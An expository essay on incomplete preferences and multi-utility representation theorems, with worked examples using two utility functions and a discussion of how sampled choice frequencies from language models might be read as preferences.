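# Multi-utility representations of incomplete preferences and the persona-mixture reading of language models

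## Incomplete preferences and how a language model makes a choice

Preferences are incomplete when they leave some pairs of options unranked. Someone may prefer a well-paid job to the same job at lower pay, yet have no ranking between the well-paid job and a badly paid one close to family. Economists and philosophers have studied such preferences since the 1960s, mostly by asking how utility theory changes if an agent can't compare every pair of options. One answer replaces the single utility function with a set of functions, and counts one option as at least as good as another only when every function in the set scores it at least as high. The same mathematics may also describe large language models, because a model trained on the writing of very many people can answer as many different characters. Whether the description fits depends on what a preference is and on how such a model arrives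 at an answer.

### Preference relations and expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes preferring one option to another, roughly, as finding it more desirable or choice-worthy. The formal theory starts from weak preference, $x \succeq y$, read "x is at least as good as y", and defines the other relations from it. An agent strictly prefers x to y when $x \succeq y$ holds and $y \succeq x$ does not. The agent is indifferent between them when both hold. When neither holds, the two options are incomparable.

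Theorists usually require a preference relation to be a preorder, which means that it is reflexive and transitive. *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory* (Hara, Ok and Riella, 2015) sets out the standard definitions. A relation is reflexive if every option is at least as good as itself, and transitive if $x \succeq y$ and $y \succeq z$ together imply $x \succeq z$. Completeness is the separate requirement that, for any $x$ and $y$, at least one of $x \succeq y$ and $y \succeq x$ holds. A complete preorder can contain ties but no incomparable pairs.

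Most real choices have uncertain results, so the theory also needs preferences over lotteries. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, which the textbook chapter *Preferences and Utility* writes as a list $[p_1{:}o_1, \dots, p_k{:}o_k]$ with probabilities that sum to one. A utility function $u$ gives each outcome a number, and the expected utility of a lottery is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability:

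$$E(u;p) = \sum_i p_i\,u(o_i).$$

Under John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's expected utility theorem, as Hara and colleagues state it, an agent ranks lotteries by the expectation of a single bounded, continuous utility function exactly when its preferences form a complete preorder and satisfy two more axioms. The first, independence, means that lottery p is at least as good as lottery q exactly when a mixture of p with some third lottery is at least as good as a mixture of q with that lottery in the same proportion. The second, continuity, requires that if the first lottery is at least as good as the second in every pair of a converging sequence, the same is true of the limit pair.

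A single utility function cannot represent incomplete preferences. Any two real numbers can be compared, so giving every option one score makes every pair either ranked or tied, leaving no way to represent two options as incomparable. Later theorems use a set of functions instead.

### Two utilities and four outcomes

In this example of a gap, two utility functions, $u_1$ and $u_2$, score four outcomes, including A and a slightly improved version of it, A+.

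| Outcome | $u_1$ | $u_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| A+ | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| A | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Q | 0.35 | 0.35 |

We say x is at least as good as y exactly when both functions give x at least as high a value as y. This relation is a preorder because, like "greater than or equal to" on numbers, it is reflexive and transitive. It ranks only two of the six pairs. A+ is better than A (0.70 against 0.60 on $u_1$, 0.40 against 0.30 on $u_2$), and A+ is better than Q (0.70 against 0.35, and 0.40 against 0.35). The other four pairs are incomparable, because $u_1$ is higher for A than for B, for A+ than for B, for A than for Q, and for Q than for B, while $u_2$ has the opposite order on each pair.

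"Neither is better" is different from a tie, as the pair A and B shows. Suppose an ordinary agent has one utility function, a weighted average that gives $u_1$ a weight of 5/9 and $u_2$ a weight of 4/9. A and B both score about 0.467, so the agent is exactly indifferent between them. Improving A to A+ raises its score to about 0.567, so the agent strictly prefers A+ to B. Any transitive agent that is indifferent between A and B would do the same. If A is as good as B, and A+ is strictly better than A, then A+ must be strictly better than B. If B were at least as good as A+, then A would be too, which contradicts the assumption that A+ is strictly better than A.

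For the agent with two utilities, A+ is better than A, but both are incomparable with B. Decision theorists call the small improvement from A to A+ "sweetening", and the usual sign that two options are incomparable is that sweetening one of them doesn't settle the comparison.

The sign works in only one direction, though. A and Q are also incomparable, but only because Q is ahead by 0.05 on $u_2$. Sweetening A adds 0.10 on $u_2$, so A+ beats Q on both functions. If a small improvement creates a preference, the original options could therefore have been tied or narrowly incomparable, and the size of the improvement matters a good deal.

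### Doubts about completeness

Von Neumann and Morgenstern, who gave expected utility its axioms, thought it "very dubious" whether an idealization that treats the completeness axiom as valid is appropriate or even convenient (quoted in McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021, *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*). They also saw roughly that dropping the axiom would lead to a utility with several components instead of one number, but they did not develop the idea.

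*Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962), by the economist Robert Aumann, was the first systematic work on incomplete preferences. It presents a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's without assuming that any two alternatives are comparable. Aumann thought that all the axioms of expected utility misdescribe real people, but completeness was the one he found "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", meaning even as a standard for rational agents. He argued that some comparisons concern situations the agent will never face, and others are too complex for any honest judgment. In another of his examples, a person prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, and reverses that preference when the odds are 25 to 75. The person declines to name the exact odds at which the two are equally good, which does not seem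 irrational.

A single choice does not establish that a person ranks the options. Defenders of completeness can argue that it does, because an agent has to act. A person offered cocoa or the lottery will end up with one of them, and on this view the choice shows which one they ranked at least as high. But someone who takes A when offered A or B may prefer A, may be indifferent, or may have no ranking and have picked only because they had to. An observer needs more choices to distinguish these cases, including some with A+ on offer.

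The same problem is more severe with language models. A person can refuse to choose, hesitate, or say that the question has no answer, but a model told to reply with one letter will nearly always do so.

### From a question to a sampled answer

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, study a typical question of this kind. The prompt describes two portfolios. Option A has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and Option B has 12% and 20%. The model must say which it prefers, replying only "A" or "B".

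The model receives this text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. From the whole sequence it computes one number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are called logits, and a higher logit means that the token is a more likely continuation. A formula known as softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of token i, then

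$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)},$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software that runs the model then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. For a longer answer it appends the token to the text and repeats the process.

The user or developer sets the temperature $\tau$, which controls how random the draw is. Suppose the logit for "A" is 2, the logit for "B" is 1, and every other token is negligible. The answer is then "A" about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5, and 62% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of drawing the top-scoring token approaches 1. At very high temperatures, all tokens in the vocabulary are almost equally likely, so most answers are neither "A" nor "B".

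The same logits can make a model look nearly undecided or completely decided, depending on the sampling temperature. A choice frequency of 73% therefore means little unless the experimenter states the temperature. Low temperatures also make gaps in the model's preferences harder to detect, because even a tiny difference between two logits then produces the same answer on every trial.

The one-token design is simple, and Buchanan and Foster test only models that answer without first writing out their reasoning. If a model does reason in text, its probability of finally answering "A" is an average over all the arguments it might have written first. The answer may then depend mostly on a random draw early in the reasoning. A few words about safety might almost always lead to the low-risk portfolio, and a few words about growth to the other one. The last token would then be close to certain in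 each run, but the answers would still differ from run to run.

An experimenter also has to fix the context. At every step the model works from all the text so far, which in a conversation includes the earlier questions and its own answers. If the experimenter starts a fresh context for each question, repeated answers to the same prompt are independent draws from one distribution. In a continuing context, each answer becomes part of the input for the next question and can shift the probabilities of the next answer.

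Asking both questions in one conversation can distinguish patterns that asking each in a fresh context cannot. Suppose an experimenter asks a model to choose between A and B, then between A+ and B, and in fresh contexts it chooses B half the time on each question. In continuing conversations, the same rates could arise in at least two ways. The answers might be independent, so that each of the four possible combinations appears in a quarter of conversations. Or the model might choose B both times in half of the conversations and reject it both times in the other half, as though one of the two utilities governed each conversation throughout. However, continuing conversations also introduce a confound, because the model may simply repeat the pattern of its earlier answer.

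### What "the model's preference" can mean

Providers of many commercial models hide the logits, so an experimenter can only collect choice frequencies, meaning how often the model answers x and how often it answers y over repeated trials. "The model prefers x to y" is then shorthand for a pattern in those frequencies under a stated prompt, temperature and context. It does not imply that the model wants anything or has any inner experience.

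There is more than one way to derive a preference relation from choice frequencies, and the choice of rule matters more than usual here. Under the simplest rule, majority, x counts as preferred to y if the model chooses x more than half the time. Buchanan and Foster use this rule to test whether models' choices are transitive, which is reasonable. But it can't be used to test for incomparability, because it makes every pair comparable by definition unless the split is exactly even. A split of 51 to 49 counts as a strict preference.

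A stricter rule counts x as preferred only when the model chooses it in, say, 95% of trials, and otherwise leaves the pair unranked. This allows for gaps, but a gap can have several causes. A model that chooses A over B half the time might be indifferent, or might switch between $u_1$ and $u_2$ from one trial to the next. It might also be responding to the layout of the question. If a model picks the first option 60% of the time regardless of what the options are, averaging over both orders gives A and B exactly 50% each. Buchanan and Foster find that moving an option to another place in the menu can change how strongly a model favours it. Sampling error adds further uncertainty. With 100 independent trials, the standard error on a frequency near one half is five percentage points, so a true 50% and a true 55% are hard to tell apart.

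The "completeness index" in their paper measures the probability that the model's answer is one of the permitted letters, so a model can score almost perfectly on it and still have large gaps in its preferences in the sense defined above.

Buchanan and Foster also prove that drawing a token by softmax is mathematically the same as taking each logit, adding an independent random error scaled by the temperature, and picking the highest total. Every sampled answer is therefore the product of one set of scores plus noise. This does not settle whether the model has a single utility, because the scores belong to the letters "A" and "B" in one particular prompt. Scores within a prompt can always be ranked because they are numbers. Buchanan and Foster point out that the real test is whether the rankings from separate prompts fit a single stable ordering of the options themselves.

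In the running example, a hypothetical model splits evenly between A and B, splits evenly between A+ and B, and always chooses A+ over A. Scores plus noise can describe each result alone, but not all three together if an even split means equal scores. A and A+ would then both have the same score as B, and so the same score as each other, yet the model always chooses A+ over A. A model that alternates between two utilities would produce all three results, but other explanations, such as sensitivity to the wording of each prompt, would need to be ruled out first.

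Does a system that answers this way have a set of utilities, in the sense that its settled choices are the ones on which all of them agree? And how could anyone tell from its answers whether it has such a set or a single utility with some noise?

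## Sets of utilities for risky options

Economists have worked out exactly which rankings of lotteries an agent with a set of utilities can have. The earliest result used a single utility function, which could not represent the whole preference.

### One function that respects every preference

Aumann assumed a preorder that satisfies independence, together with a weak form of continuity. McCarthy and colleagues restate the continuity condition as follows. Suppose that mixing any share of x into y, however small, gives something strictly better than z. Then z can't be strictly better than y itself. Write $E_p(u)$ for the expected utility of lottery p under the function u. For lotteries over finitely many outcomes, Aumann's axioms guarantee at least one u with two properties:

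$$p \succ q \;\Rightarrow\; E_p(u) > E_q(u), \qquad p \sim q \;\Rightarrow\; E_p(u) = E_q(u).$$

If the agent strictly prefers one lottery to another, u therefore gives it a higher number, and if the agent is indifferent between them, u gives them equal numbers. The converses don't hold, because u also gives numbers to lotteries that the agent can't compare, and one of those numbers will usually be higher.

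Extending the running example from outcomes to lotteries shows how much this loses. The agent now counts lottery p as at least as good as lottery q exactly when p's expected value is at least as high as q's on both $u_1$ and $u_2$. The plain average of the two functions, v, has both of Aumann's properties. It gives 0.55 to A+, 0.50 to B, 0.45 to A and 0.35 to Q. It correctly ranks A+ above A and Q, but it also ranks the other four pairs, on which the agent has no preference. An average with 80% of the weight on $u_1$ has Aumann's properties too, but it disagrees with v about two of those four pairs, ranking both A and Q above B.

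One cannot recover the agent's preferences from v, because v is consistent with an ordinary agent who maximises it, with the agent with two utilities, and with an agent who ranks A+ above A and has no view on any other pair of outcomes. The function is still useful for making decisions. Evren (2012) points out in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* that if an option maximises v, the agent prefers nothing else on the menu to it. Offered A or B, an agent following v takes B, which is permissible, but v does not show that taking A would have been permissible too.

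Some of the paper's other results needed correction. In 1964 Aumann reported that Theorem B was false as stated. The theorem holds if finitely many linear functions define the preference, as in the running example, or under a stronger continuity assumption. Aumann published another corrigendum in 2019.

### The theorem for a set of functions

In *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) recovered the whole preference by using as many utility functions as needed. In their setting, the possible prizes form a compact metric space X. Roughly, this means that any two prizes have a distance between them, and that a sequence of prizes can't go off to infinity or approach a prize outside the set. Any finite set of prizes qualifies, as does the set of all sums of money from zero to a million dollars.

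The axioms are that the preference is a preorder, that it satisfies independence, and that it is continuous, in the sense that weak preference survives limits. These are von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms with completeness removed, although Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), in *Harsanyi’s aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, note that the continuity axiom is slightly stronger than the usual one. A preference satisfies all three exactly when there is a set U of continuous utility functions on X such that, for all lotteries p and q,

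$$p \succsim q \iff E_p(u) \ge E_q(u) \ \text{ for every } u \in U.$$

Because the implication now holds in both directions, U fully determines the preference, including which lotteries it leaves unranked. Two lotteries p and q are incomparable when one function in U gives p a higher expected utility and another gives q a higher one. Danan and colleagues credit the version for finitely many outcomes both to a 1998 paper by Lloyd Shapley and Manel Baucells and to Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok. They also note that the preference is complete exactly when a single function can represent it, in which case the theorem reduces to the ordinary expected utility theorem.

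A multi-utility representation requires continuity as well as independence. An agent who ranks lotteries by $u_1$ and uses $u_2$ only to break ties has complete preferences that satisfy independence, but no set of utility functions represents them. Suppose the agent compares lotteries between A and B with Q, which scores 0.35 on $u_1$. A lottery with a 37.5% chance of A also scores 0.35 on $u_1$, and its score of 0.6125 on $u_2$ puts it above Q. If the chance of A is any lower, the lottery scores below Q on $u_1$, and the agent strictly prefers Q. Expected utilities are continuous in the probabilities, so any set of utility functions that ranks Q at least as high as every lottery with a smaller chance of A must also rank Q at least as high as the lottery at 37.5%, which contradicts the agent's preference.

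### The proof for finitely many outcomes

The proof for n outcomes is short and shows where the utilities come from. Each lottery is a list of n probabilities, so the difference $p-q$ is a list of n numbers that sum to zero. Its entries are positive for the outcomes that are more likely under p than under q.

Independence implies that only this difference matters. Suppose $p \succsim q$, and suppose another pair of lotteries has the same difference, $p'-q' = p-q$. Rearranging gives $p+q' = p'+q$, so a half-half mixture of p and q′ is the same lottery as a half-half mixture of p′ and q. By independence, mixing q′ into both sides of $p \succsim q$ preserves the ranking:

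$$\tfrac12 p + \tfrac12 q' \;\succsim\; \tfrac12 q + \tfrac12 q'.$$

The left side equals $\tfrac12 p' + \tfrac12 q$. Both sides contain q with weight one half, so by independence $p' \succsim q'$. A similar argument covers differences that are multiples of one another. In the running example, moving ten percentage points of probability from A to A+ is an improvement whatever the rest of the lottery is, and so is moving twenty.

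Let K be the set of all positive multiples of differences $p-q$ with $p \succsim q$. K is a cone because multiplying a member by a positive number gives another member. The cone is convex because adding two members also gives a member. If $p \succsim q$ and $r \succsim s$, then independence and transitivity imply that the half-half mixture of p and r ranks at least as high as the half-half mixture of q and s. K is also closed, meaning that it contains its own boundary. Any small enough list that sums to zero is the difference between some lottery and the uniform lottery, which gives every outcome probability 1/n. Continuity therefore ensures that the part of K near zero is closed, and scaling extends this result to the rest of K.

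The next step uses a standard fact of geometry, the separating hyperplane theorem. If a point lies outside a closed convex cone, some flat surface through the origin has the whole cone on one side (the cone may touch the surface) and the point strictly on the other. Suppose the agent does not regard p as at least as good as q. Then $d = p-q$ lies outside K, and there is a list of numbers $u = (u_1, \dots, u_n)$, one for each outcome, with

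$$\sum_i u_i k_i \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } k \in K, \qquad \sum_i u_i d_i < 0.$$

The numbers $u_i$, one per outcome, form a utility function $u$, and the sum $\sum_i u_i(p_i-q_i)$ equals $E_p(u)-E_q(u)$. (The subscripts here number the outcomes, not the two functions in the example.) So $u$ is consistent with all the agent's weak preferences and gives $p$ a strictly lower expected utility than $q$.

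Let U be the set of all utility functions consistent with all of the agent's weak preferences. If $p \succsim q$, then by definition every member of U assigns p at least as much utility as q. If not, the previous step showed that some member of U assigns p less utility than q. Together, these two cases prove the theorem. In the running example, K is the wedge between two planes, one for each utility. The difference $B - A$ lies outside K because $u_1$ assigns B less utility than A, and $A - B$ lies outside K because $u_2$ assigns A less utility than B.

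### Infinitely many prizes

The same strategy works with infinitely many prizes, but closedness is harder to secure. Convergence of lotteries has only one sensible meaning when there are finitely many prizes, but several when there are infinitely many, and each gives a different continuity axiom. Dubra and colleagues define lotteries as converging when their expected values converge for every continuous function on the prize space. Each separating surface then corresponds to a continuous utility function.

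Dubra and his co-authors left open whether the result also holds for simple lotteries, each with finitely many possible prizes, when the prizes come from an arbitrary set. Leonetti (2022) proved in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries* that the representation exists whenever the set of prizes is countable, meaning that the prizes can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. For every uncountable set, some preference satisfies the axioms but has no representation. Leonetti's continuity axiom controls only the limits of sequences, and in a large enough space a cone can contain the limit of every convergent sequence of its members and still not be closed. The separating hyperplane theorem then does not apply.

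McCarthy and colleagues found a similar limit in a more abstract setting. They use a weaker axiom called mixture continuity. It requires that the proportions at which a mixture is at least as good as a fixed option form a closed set, and that the proportions at which it is at most as good do too. This axiom is enough for a multi-utility representation when the space of lotteries has countable dimension. In every space of uncountable dimension, they construct a preference that satisfies the axiom but has no such representation. Adding another axiom restores the result. It requires a countable list of ranked pairs such that the gap in value between any ranked pair is at most a finite multiple of some gap on the list.

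These difficulties don't arise in experiments with language models, which use a finite list of outcomes. Leonetti notes that for a finite list, it is enough that the weights at which one mixture is at least as good as another always form a closed set.

### What the preference reveals about the set

It would be convenient if the functions in U were the agent's separate points of view, ready to be counted. They aren't, because many different sets give the same preference. Multiplying a function by a positive number changes none of its comparisons, and neither does adding a constant to it. Adding v, the average of $u_1$ and $u_2$, to the set makes no difference either, since v favours a lottery whenever both of the others do. The exact statement, in Leonetti's notation, is that two sets U and V represent the same preference only if $\langle U\rangle = \langle V\rangle$, where

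$$\langle U \rangle = \overline{\mathrm{co}}\big(\mathrm{cone}(U) + \{\theta e : \theta \in \mathbb{R}\}\big).$$

Here e is the function that gives every outcome the value 1, cone(U) contains all positive multiples of functions in U, "co" adds all weighted averages, and the bar adds their limits. The preference determines this closed convex cone of functions, but not the set U itself.

Suppose that in a crowd of 100 characters, one has utility $u_1$, one has $u_2$, and the other 98 have $v$. The whole crowd agrees on exactly the rankings that the first two agree on, so nobody could learn from the unanimous preference that the other 98 exist. But $u_1$ and $u_2$ lie on the edges of the cone, so any finite set that represents the preference must include both, up to scale and an added constant. An observer who knew the whole preference could therefore recover the two extreme views, but not how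 many characters hold them or anything about the characters in between.

Even the extreme views may be infinite in number. One example in Danan and colleagues has only four outcomes and a utility function for every point of a disc, so the cone is round and has infinitely many edges. An additional axiom is needed to guarantee that a finite set of utility functions is enough.

The theorem does not assign weights to the functions, for two reasons. First, p is at least as good as q only if every function scores p at least as high as q. If one character in a million scores p below q, the condition fails, just as it would if half of them did. Changing the proportions of characters has no effect on the preference as long as some remain at each extreme. Second, weights have no meaning without a common scale. In the example, A and B tie when $u_1$ gets a weight of 5/9. Multiplying $u_1$ by ten leaves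 the agent's preferences unchanged, but under the same weights A then scores far higher than B.

A persona mixture is a weighted collection of characters, and the weights would show up in how often each answer appears. The theorem does not cover these frequencies, which is a large gap for anyone who wants to apply it to a mixture. It describes which options are at least as good as others, but leaves open what the agent picks when neither of two options is at least as good as the other.

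The mathematics is also equally consistent with different explanations of where the functions come from. Leonetti mentions a person unsure of their future tastes, a decision maker made up of several people, and a car buyer weighing price against safety and style. Evren compares the agent in the theorem to a coalition that acts only on unanimous improvements.

### Strict preference

p is strictly better than q when every function in U gives p at least as high a value as q and at least one gives it a higher value. Some functions may therefore give equal values to two options that the agent ranks strictly. For example, the lottery with a 37.5% chance of A and a 62.5% chance of B is strictly better than Q, yet $u_1$ gives both 0.35. Someone who predicted the agent's choices by maximising $u_1$ alone might predict Q, which the agent would never choose over that lottery.

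Evren avoids this by requiring the set to be compact and every function in it to have both of Aumann's properties. One lottery is then strictly better than another only when every function assigns it a strictly higher expected utility. If the set consists of $u_1$, $u_2$ and the averages between them, the lottery with a 37.5% chance of A is incomparable with Q, but any increase in the chance of A makes it strictly better than Q. Evren's theorem needs a different continuity axiom, under which a strict preference still holds after any small enough change to either lottery. A preference of Evren's kind can also satisfy the continuity axiom of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok only if it contains no strict preferences or no incomparable pairs.

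If the set of utilities need not be compact, we can replace $u_1$ and $u_2$ with all their weighted averages, excluding the two functions themselves. Every average gives some weight to both functions, so every average has Aumann's properties, and together the averages still represent the original preference. Leandro Gorno's *A strict expected multi-utility theorem* (2017) belongs to this line of work, and McCarthy and colleagues relate it to their own results on when a representation can consist entirely of functions that respect strict preference. The choice between these versions hardly matters in an experiment, because they differ only on exact ties, which no finite number of trials can establish.

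### A lottery that beats Q when neither prize does

A lottery that yields A or B on a fair coin toss has an expected value of $\tfrac12(0.60)+\tfrac12(0.20)=0.40$ on $u_1$ and $\tfrac12(0.30)+\tfrac12(0.80)=0.55$ on $u_2$. Q scores 0.35 on both, so the agent strictly prefers the lottery to Q, even though A and B are each incomparable with Q.

A biased coin can also work. If the lottery gives A with probability w, it scores $0.2+0.4w$ on $u_1$ and $0.8-0.5w$ on $u_2$, and it beats Q for every w from 0.375 to 0.9.

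No agent with a single expected utility could have these preferences. If such an agent prefers neither A nor B to Q, then Q scores at least as high as each of them, and so at least as high as any lottery between them. With two utilities, a lottery between A and B can beat Q on both functions if each prize scores high on the function where the other scores low. No weighted average of $u_1$ and $u_2$ ranks Q first among the three. Q comes closest at the weighting where A and B tie, and both still score well above it there.

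Evren notes that his theory allows a 50-50 lottery between two options to be preferred to a third, even when no two of the three options are comparable. He contrasts his theory with one by Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti that rules this pattern out. Whether it should be ruled out is disputed.

### The Negative Dominance objection

The coin toss violates Negative Dominance, an axiom that the philosopher Harvey Lederman introduced in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023). Under this axiom, an agent who strictly prefers one lottery to another must strictly prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. The axiom is hardly controversial for agents with complete preferences, because if no outcome of the first lottery is better than any outcome of the second, then the best outcome of the first is no better than the worst outcome of the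 second.

The case for extending it to incomplete preferences is that a lottery is only a way of getting one of its prizes. In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman (2023) imagines Mira, who likes both marbles and matchsticks. One trade would bring her four matchsticks and cost two marbles, and another would bring her four marbles and cost two matchsticks. She has no preference between either trade and keeping what she owns. Someone offers to toss a coin to decide which trade to carry out. On average she would gain one marble and one matchstick, which she would happily accept as a gift, but she would actually get one of the two trades, and she prefers neither to what she has. Lederman argues that if she doesn't enjoy gambling for its own sake, nothing would explain a preference for the coin toss.

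One might answer that Mira shouldn't value a lottery by averaging its marbles and matchsticks separately. That average is the same for a coin toss that brings four of each or costs two of each, which is a very different gamble. Lederman agrees that this is suspicious, and so derives the conflict from weaker assumptions. Mira is neutral about risk when only one good is at stake, so a coin toss for plus or minus four matchsticks is as good to her as no change, and likewise for marbles. By independence, a four-sided die with the prizes (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4), where each pair lists matchsticks first and marbles second, is also as good to her as no change.

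Now suppose we improve the die by adding four marbles to the second prize, making it (−4, 4), and four matchsticks to the last, making it (4, −4). Mira must prefer this improved die to no change. Its prizes also fall into pairs that differ in only one good. A coin toss between (−4, 4) and (0, 4) is worth (−2, 4) to her, and one between (4, 0) and (4, −4) is worth (4, −2). By independence again, the improved die is as good as a coin toss between (−2, 4) and (4, −2), which are the original two trades. She must therefore prefer a coin toss between those trades to no change, which contradicts Negative Dominance.

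Since any set of expected utilities satisfies independence, anyone who holds that Mira's attitudes are reasonable has to choose between such sets and Negative Dominance. Negative Dominance is hard to dismiss as too strong, because it avoids a problem with a stronger principle, which the philosopher Caspar Hare calls Recognition. Recognition compares prizes state by state and permits either option if neither is preferable in any state. If one lottery gives A on heads and B on tails, and a second gives B on heads and A+ on tails, Recognition permits choosing the first, because A and B are incomparable and so are B and A+. Yet the second lottery offers the same chances with A+ in place of A. Negative Dominance doesn't have this consequence, because one outcome of the second lottery, A+, is preferable to one outcome of the first, A.

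The most direct reply is to reject Negative Dominance. If a matchstick is worth t marbles, one of Mira's trades gains $4t-2$ marbles and the other gains $4-2t$. For any positive t, at least one of these is positive, and so is their average, $t+1$. The coin toss is therefore worth taking at every rate of exchange, though which prize makes it worthwhile varies with the rate. Negative Dominance requires a single prize that is better at every rate, and a defender of sets of utilities can say that this requirement is too strong. The reply is most persuasive if each rate is a real point of view, such as a committee member's. It is weaker for Mira as Lederman describes her, because she has no hidden exchange rate that she is failing to discover, and it isn't obvious why utility functions that belong to nobody should explain what she wants.

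Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, come to think that rejecting Negative Dominance is most natural for anyone who believes in incomparability, especially someone who sees it as indeterminacy between complete rankings. They show that Negative Dominance also conflicts with a principle about people's prospects. Suppose that the lives of an artist and a banker are incomparable, even if the artist's life is slightly improved. In one lottery, a coin decides which of two people becomes an artist and which becomes a banker. In another, both become slightly better-off artists on heads and bankers on tails. Each person has better prospects in the second lottery, but each of its outcomes is incomparable with each outcome of the first. Giving up independence doesn't remove the conflict, because the argument never uses it. Spears takes the result as an argument against incompleteness,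 Tarsney rejects the principle about prospects, and Lederman rejects Negative Dominance. Anyone who rejects Negative Dominance must also reject principles like Recognition, which some defenders of incomparability accept.

Another option is to keep Negative Dominance and drop independence. Lederman constructs a consistent theory that does this, in which the agent values a lottery at its average only if all its possible outcomes are comparable with one another. The agent still prefers any lottery that improves the chances of better outcomes. But the theory has odd implications for mixtures. Mira is indifferent between no change and the coin toss for matchsticks, and likewise for marbles, but she is not indifferent between no change and the four-sided die that combines the two tosses. The usual justification for violating independence is that mixing can change how secure a gamble is, and Lederman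 doesn't see how that could apply here. He also found no utility formula that represents such preferences.

Lederman also shows that some sets of utilities do satisfy Negative Dominance, which narrows the conflict. His example contains every function that never goes down when either good increases, including functions that jump from 0 to 1 at some threshold. An agent with that set isn't risk-neutral even about marbles alone. The same approach works for A, B and Q if we add a third function, $u_3$, which gives 1 to A+ and Q and 0 to A and B.

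| Option | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1 |
| A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Q | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Coin toss for A or B | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0 |

The agent ranks the four outcomes just as before, but it no longer prefers the coin toss to Q, because $u_3$ assigns 0 to the coin toss and 1 to Q. A single function that puts Q above both A and B is enough to remove the preference, even if every other function assigns the coin toss a higher value than Q. An observer who saw only choices among the four outcomes could not tell the agent with two utilities from the agent with three.

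## Sets of rankings and sets of beliefs

Choices among sure outcomes leave even more open, because every preorder over such outcomes has a set of utility functions that represents it, whether or not anything in the agent corresponds to those functions. An agent with only one utility function can also have gaps in its preferences if it has no settled view of how likely the possible results are. Gaps in a model's choices are therefore not enough to show that it has several utilities.

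### A set of utilities for every preorder

Evren and Ok (2011), in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, worked out the theory for options of any kind. One of their results, as Alcantud, Bosi and Zuanon restate it in *Richter-Peleg multi-utility representations of preorders* (2015), is that every preorder on any set of options has a multi-utility representation. A short construction proves it, using one function for each option x:

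$$u_x(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \succsim x,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose $y \succsim z$. Whenever $u_x(z)=1$, z is at least as good as x, so by transitivity y is too, and $u_x(y)=1$. So no function gives z a higher value than y. Conversely, suppose every function gives y at least as high a value as z. One of these functions is $u_z$, which gives z the value 1 because z is at least as good as itself. Then $u_z(y)=1$, which means $y \succsim z$.

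For the four outcomes of the running example, the construction gives four functions.

| Outcome | $u_{A+}$ | $u_A$ | $u_B$ | $u_Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

These functions rank A+ above both A and Q and leave the other four pairs unranked, as $u_1$ and $u_2$ do. The last column shows $u_3$, the function that removed the preference for the coin toss over Q.

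Conversely, any set of functions defines a preorder in this way. So when the options don't include lotteries, a preference relation has a multi-utility representation exactly when it is a preorder. Even the agent who ranks lotteries by $u_1$ and uses $u_2$ only to break ties has such a representation, if we treat each lottery as a separate option and drop the requirement that the functions be expected utilities. An experimenter who fits a set of utilities to a model's choices among sure outcomes has tested only whether those choices are transitive. Learning more requires using lotteries, where independence can fail, or limiting the number of functions.

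Requiring the functions to be continuous adds little. The functions in the construction jump from 0 to 1, which looks artificial when options vary smoothly. For someone who prefers more money to less, the construction gives a separate function for every sum, although the single function $u(y)=y$ would do. If all the functions are continuous, the preorder must be closed, which means that weak preference is preserved in limits. Bosi and Zuanon, in *Continuity and continuous multi-utility representations of nontotal preorders*, cite a theorem by V. L. Levin that, conversely, every closed preorder on a broad class of spaces, including the real line and the plane, has a continuous multi-utility representation. On a finite list of outcomes, every function is continuous, so the requirement adds nothing.

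Evren and Ok call the requirements for these representations "surprisingly weak", except when the set of functions must be finite. A theorem by Alcantud and colleagues gives one reason for the exception. Suppose the options form a connected space, such as all sums of money in some range, and the agent strictly prefers at least one option to another. If finitely many continuous functions represent the preference, and each gives a strictly higher value to any strictly preferred option, then the preference must be complete.

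To see why, take any option x. The options strictly better than x are those that score higher than x on all n functions. For each function, the options that score higher than x form an open set, and the overlap of finitely many open sets is open. The options at least as good as x form a closed set, and the same two facts hold for the options worse than x. David Schmeidler's lemma shows that these properties rule out incomparable pairs on a connected space. The overlap of infinitely many open sets need not be open, so the result doesn't extend to infinite sets of functions. It also doesn't apply to our $u_1$ and $u_2$ on lotteries, because each of them gives equal values to some lotteries that the agent ranks strictly.

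### How many rankings a preference needs

The smallest number of utility functions that can represent a preference is a property of the preference itself. The order dimension of a ranking without ties is the smallest number of complete rankings, also without ties, such that one option is above another in the original ranking exactly when it is above it in all of them. Dushnik and Miller introduced order dimension in 1941, and *Finite multi-utility representable preferences and Pareto orderings* (Candeal, 2024) connects it to utilities. If the options are countable, n utility functions can represent the ranking exactly when n complete rankings can. Utility functions may contain ties, but one can break the ties in each function by consulting the others in turn.

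Take A+, A and Q from the running example. A+ is above the other two, and A and Q are incomparable. One complete ranking can't leave that gap, but two can:

$$A^+ > A > Q \qquad\text{and}\qquad A^+ > Q > A.$$

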